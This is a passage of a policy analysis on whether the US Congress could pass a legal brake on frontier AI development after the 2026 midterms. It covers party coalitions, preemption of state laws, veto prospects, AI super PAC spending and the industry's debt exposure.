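Most of the proposals with Republican sponsors focus on what a company may release or keep running. Under many of them, a lab that could not release a model could still use it to build the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act draft has both a Republican sponsor and a power over the pace of development itself. That sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, did not mention pace when she explained her support. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said that companies should show "they've done their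 homework" before wide use and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

### State laws as a bargaining chip

Maloy's point about Utah concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. AI companies generally want preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Members of Congress can therefore offer it in exchange for federal limits, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did by overriding state laws on AI development for three years.

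The revised version left stronger state laws in place. It had no Republican sponsor when Hashim and colleagues compared the three main bills in early December, although Trahan was still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the first version with her. Maloy's sponsorship of a bill without preemption suggests that at least some Republicans don't require preemption in return for their support.

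An earlier vote supports this reading. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. Many Republicans care about states' rights, and Republican governors had objected to losing control over child safety and consumer protection. The senators agreed only on removing the moratorium, so the vote does not show that 99 of them would support a federal brake.

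Democrats also disagree about whether to accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, which leaves room for a deal on a strong one. Some safety advocates were less willing to bargain. California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws, and they might value those laws more than a federal promise.

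### A coalition across party lines

On September 15 Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, joined Sanders at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, where both urged the government to slow the AI race. The two men agree on very little else, and Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, called their joint appearance perhaps the strangest sight of a strange week.

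The alliance was about a year old by then. Bannon had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, along with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

These people reach similar conclusions for very different reasons. Religious conservatives tend to worry about human dignity and the family, while populists tend to worry about the power of technology companies. Unions want to protect jobs, and safety researchers fear AI that nobody can control. Company leaders who support regulation often want their rivals to face the same limits. Nearly all of them can agree that people should stay in control of AI, that chatbots should not harm children, and that workers should not bear all the losses from automation.

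The day after the assembly, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and at least 17 other organizations sent a letter to Senate leaders. The signers included the Future of Life Institute; the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage; and the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no preemption of stronger state laws.

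The letter did not call for a slowdown, even though the Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited. It described its requests as a minimum, which is probably why such different groups could sign it. Broad alliances tend to agree only on their members' weakest demand, which here was supervised development.

Protecting children, like compensating displaced workers, doesn't require a brake on frontier AI. The letter listed further child-safety rules for chatbots as a separate measure deserving attention. If Congress passed only those rules, some family groups might consider the most urgent problem solved, while the risk that worries safety researchers would be unchanged.

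Members also disagree about who should have the power to stop a model. Trahan told the assembly that her bill would give AI safety to the Commerce Department so that the work happened in public view, which it would not if security agencies ran it. Hawley's bill would give the job to the Energy Department, which also oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Populists who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley may be uneasy about any permanent arrangement in which government experts and AI companies decide together.

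Companies are the least predictable members of these coalitions. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". But Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the Senate bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted more public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models. Hashim judged that Anthropic's own draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

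A coalition like this is better at stopping a bill than passing one, because a bill's opponents don't need to agree on a replacement. In June, groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the broad AI bill from which the FRONTIER Act came, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). To pass a brake, supporters would have to agree on one text and defend it for months, even though each had reasons to want something else.

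### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the legislative schedule will change first. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Johnson will no longer be able to delay votes on them. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to compel companies to produce documents and compel executives to testify, without needing the president's signature. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

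Passing a law is harder. Suppose Democrats held 51 seats in the Senate and 225 in the House. They would need nine Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 16 Republican senators and 65 Republican representatives, about a third of the Republicans in each house.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how much a bill's chances depend on keeping the issue from becoming partisan. Each percentage assumes that the bill has passed the previous step, and the last column multiplies them. The table leaves out veto overrides.

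| Situation | Leaders allow a vote | 60 senators agree | President signs | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican Congress, Trump president, issue not partisan | 10% | 40% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Democratic Congress, Trump president, issue not partisan | 80% | 40% | 15% | 4.8% |
| Democratic Congress, Trump president, partisan issue | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Democratic Congress and president, issue not partisan | 80% | 40% | 90% | 29% |
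| Democratic Congress and president, partisan issue | 95% | 10% | 95% | 9% |

With these numbers, a Democratic Congress makes a law eight times as likely, but the whole gain disappears if AI restraint then becomes a Democratic cause. Even with a Democratic president, making the issue partisan cuts the chance by more than two thirds because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. A committed Democratic majority could pass a brake alone if it abolished that rule, but a later Republican majority could repeal the brake just as easily.

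The new Democratic majority will have some reason to make the issue partisan anyway. Democrats can use hearings to blame Trump for ignoring the danger, which may help them in 2028, and they can campaign on a bill he vetoes. If they wanted a law before 2028, they would probably let Republicans such as Hawley and Maloy take much of the credit.

### How firm the veto is

Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defence bill. He had rejected it partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. Supporters of an AI bill could try to attach it to the next defence bill, since blocking money for the armed forces is politically riskier for a president than vetoing an AI bill on its own.

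Trump has also signed bills he disliked when a veto seemed pointless. In 2017 he signed sanctions on Russia that limited his power to lift them, after they passed 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. In November 2025, after months of calling the Jeffrey Epstein matter a hoax, he signed a bill ordering the release of government files on the sex offender. The House had passed it 427 to 1.

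So his September posts don't prove that he would veto every AI bill. But a nearly unanimous Congress left him little choice in both cases, and neither law threatened an industry he considers vital to beating China. A bill that only required outside audits and incident reports might attract that kind of majority, especially since the companies promised something similar in the Accord. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much less likely to attract one, because the objection about China applies to it directly.

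### The forecast for 2029

Basu judged in September that federal consensus on AI regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026 and unlikely until early 2029. The first part has held so far, as the Senate talks stalled and no frontier AI law had passed by early December. This only weakly supports the longer forecast, because Congress rarely passes a major law on any subject in three months.

The best evidence against the longer forecast is how quickly the bills changed. In July, the leading House bill would have overridden state laws. By December, three detailed bills included a power to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, and one had a Republican sponsor. Solender adds that cooperation between the parties tends to revive in a crisis. He points to the Congress elected in 2020, which passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties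 after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. However, the president at the time was a Democrat who wanted those laws.

The forecast is more convincing for some brakes than for others. Basu allowed that pressure might produce narrow bipartisan measures, and a law on testing or emergency shutdowns could pass in 2027 or 2028 if incidents continued. A binding limit on the pace of development could pass before 2029 only if Trump changed his mind or about a third of congressional Republicans supported it. So far, only one Republican has backed a bill of that kind.

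Supporters have a reason to accept a compromise early. If Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, it would take full effect almost two years sooner than if supporters waited for a new president. But until 2029, Trump's commerce secretary would hold the act's emergency halting powers and might never use them.

Both parties have begun to argue about how to present AI in the 2028 election. In an essay for *Transformer*, Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan, in another essay there, told Democrats not to wait until 2028 to act. If both nominees promise safeguards, the next president could find 60 votes in the Senate for some kind of brake. Moran's condition that the country keep moving fast suggests that those votes would be for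 testing AI systems, and that support for slowing AI development is much less certain.

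## Whether investment and lobbying can hold off restraint

Even if the public supports a brake, the owners of data centres, chips and shares in AI companies may fight it harder as they invest more. The elections of November 2026 were the first large public test of the industry's political spending.

### Why past spending matters in politics

Sunk costs shouldn't affect a decision, because nothing can recover them. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre. The centre will earn $12 billion if the company can train frontier models in it, and $4 billion if a brake limits the company to running existing models. The $10 billion is gone either way, so a government should weigh the brake's benefits against the $8 billion of lost earnings.

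But the company has more reason to fight the law if it comes after construction. If the law passes before construction, the company can keep its $10 billion and give up only the $2 billion of profit it expected. If the law passes afterwards, the company loses $8 billion, four times as much, although the danger from AI hasn't changed.

Promises of future payments create more opponents of restraint. The Federal Reserve estimates that companies have committed about $3 trillion to future leases and guarantees for data centres, according to 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). A company with a long lease owes rent even if a new law leaves half the building idle. If it can't pay, the landlord loses money too, and so might the bank that lent to the landlord.

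### Who would share the losses

Figures in the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability suggest that these losses could spread widely. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. 樊 (2026) adds in a summary, *美联储重磅报告*, that this borrowing made up about 31 percent of investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt of this kind is outstanding. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, the borrowers owe about $150 million a day in interest, whether or not the law lets them train new models.

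The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of this is probably safe, because it includes large technology firms with other income. But chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips their customers use as collateral, so a brake that made chips less useful could cost a chipmaker both sales and payouts on those guarantees. Many pension funds and people saving for retirement are also exposed, because they own funds that track the whole stock market.

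Governments also worry about growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and business investment rose 16.1 percent (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*). An earlier official estimate showed investment in information-processing equipment rising 37.4 percent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

These figures exaggerate how much a brake would reduce growth, because the United States imports much of the equipment. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. If companies stopped buying servers, imports would fall along with investment. Chinn's calculation does not separate out the construction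 of data centres and power stations, which creates more work inside the country.

The stock market is a better reason for concern. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices and warns that the economy is vulnerable to the collapse of an AI bubble. A brake that alarmed investors could therefore hurt shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI. Even if the bubble would have burst anyway, voters would probably blame the politicians who had just passed the brake.

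Some people would gain from slower AI investment. Baker argues that AI is taking construction workers and equipment away from other projects, and notes that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Many analysts also think AI spending explains most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates, though Baker is not sure. If they are right, a slowdown could make mortgages cheaper, but homebuyers are unlikely to lobby for an AI law for that reason.

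### The November 2026 elections

The technology industries tried to protect their interests through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 federal elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, examined the twelve competitive races with a declared winner by the morning of November 4. The PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

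Most of the money in White's figures for the nine lost races came from crypto groups, which spent $64 million in Ohio and failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. AI groups spent only about $7 million, roughly a tenth of the total.

AI groups were also divided over regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million. So most of the money was not spent to prevent restraint.

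| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
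| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's support a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, although Gage finds only $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost to the Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, who called the senator "Data Center Darline."

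The two main networks had already spent more in June, on a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that legislators who sponsor AI laws could face costly campaigns against them, but it had not won the nomination for a clear opponent of regulation.

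After that, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, notes that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI. The industry's supporters evidently doubted that defending it would win votes.

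### Separating the money from the party

All nine losing candidates on White's list were Republicans, and Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, and more than 40 House seats by Gage's count. Many of these Republicans would have lost whatever the super PACs did. The advertising may also have helped candidates who still lost. For example, it could have reduced Graham's losing margin from six points to four.

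In the races Public First's network entered, the candidates' party predicted the results better than their backers' views on AI regulation did. The network supported Democrats and Republicans with similar positions on AI, but their results split mainly by party. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future won, while a Republican supported by Public First lost.

Primaries remove this problem because the candidates belong to the same party. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and nearly two thirds of it ($30.8 million) backed winners. That is a much better record than in competitive November races, but it doesn't prove that the money worked, since the groups may have chosen candidates who were likely to win.

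Newsweek's scorecard of legislators' views on AI has a similar weakness. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters". But if, say, 80 percent of the Republicans in close races were boosters, about 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters by chance alone. The figure would be informative only if boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts.

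Rich donors with other interests did badly too. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) describes defeats for candidates backed by Elon Musk and for two billionaires who ran for office. An exit poll cited by Gage found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people tend to sound more concerned when a pollster asks about one subject by itself. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

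### What the losses could change in Congress

Races that were never close made up 61 percent of those the super PACs entered but only 18 percent of their spending, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). A group that spends money on a candidate who is sure to win can't be trying to change the result. White thinks the super PACs are buying or rewarding loyalty and improving their record of wins. Whether the money secured loyalty will become clear only when the new members vote on AI bills.

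The groups also depend on legislators' fear of them. After crypto money helped to defeat Brown in 2024, the head of the crypto company Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Suppose a senator thinks that voting for a brake carries a 30 percent chance of provoking a large campaign, which would reduce their chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. The expected loss from the vote is then three points. If Brown's return persuades the senator that such a campaign would reduce their chance by only two points, the expected loss falls to 0.6 points. White and Hashim both expect legislators to be less afraid of the super PACs now.

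But lobbyists working after an election have to persuade only a few legislators or their staff, while advertisers before it have to persuade thousands of voters, most of whom are wary of AI. The lobbying is often about details that voters never notice, such as which models a law covers or when it takes effect. Companies have an advantage in these discussions because they know the technology and the government often lacks its own experts.

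The industry can also afford to spend much more. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, which is less than five hours of interest on the industry's publicly traded debt at the assumed rate of 5 percent. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. According to Stan, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But companies that agree may shift their money to lobbying.

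The election may matter mainly through the size of the Democratic majority. Hashim's early count gave the party as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on an AI bill and 11 to override a veto. Hashim thinks such a majority makes strong legislation much more likely in 2027, and expects companies to soften their opposition to avoid antagonizing Congress or a possible Democratic president. If so, the money already invested could make companies more willing to compromise, since a company with large debts has good reason to stay on good terms with the people who will regulate it.

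### When investors might want a brake

Investment can also create support for rules, because a brake harms some owners more than others. Suppose an outside audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 4 percent for a company with $500 million. The larger company might welcome the requirement, which is one reason people suspect regulatory capture.

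Some owners could even profit from slower progress. If a model earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it, and a pacing rule stretches the time between models from six months to nine, each model earns $9 billion instead of $6 billion. This works only if customers keep paying and no foreign rival offers something better. Limits on new data centres could also raise the value of existing ones, because companies with space to rent could charge more for it, though companies that need more computing would suffer. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American capacity.

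Heavy debt can also make companies less likely to slow down voluntarily but more interested in a law that slows all of them. An indebted company that slows alone may lose customers to its rivals and still has to pay its lenders. If its rivals must follow the same rule, the company has a better chance of keeping those customers.

Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm, reported by Gage, shows that a company building frontier AI will pay to promote regulation. But companies have the most reason to support brakes that hurt their rivals more than themselves. A strict cap on training would reduce the value of every large cluster built for training, so few of the clusters' owners would probably support it. Investors are more likely to support audits, and perhaps waiting periods, than a moratorium.

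### Why a few large companies are easier to regulate

The high cost of frontier AI keeps it in the hands of a few companies, which makes a brake easier to enforce. EconoTimes reports that seven technology companies held more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-2026. Inspectors could realistically watch companies this large and their training sites. If each site had a 1 percent chance of hiding a serious violation, the chance of at least one hidden violation would be 18 percent with 20 sites, but it would be almost certain with 1,000.

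Borrowing could also help inspectors, because a loan for a data centre usually leaves a record of who is building it and how much it will cost. A government could then learn about a large cluster before the chips arrive. It could also forbid banks to finance companies that break the rules. Private lenders would be harder to monitor, and the Federal Reserve already struggles to measure how much they have lent for AI.

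However, concentration can make a brake harder to pass. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A handful of AI companies can agree on a lobbying plan much more easily than millions of worried voters. So far the companies have partly wasted this advantage, because supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic have spent millions of dollars opposing each other.

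A financial crash would weaken the companies' lobbying, but it could make a later brake harder to enforce. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips, perhaps to many smaller buyers in several countries. Unless a government had already registered them and required owners to report sales, inspectors might not know where the chips had gone.
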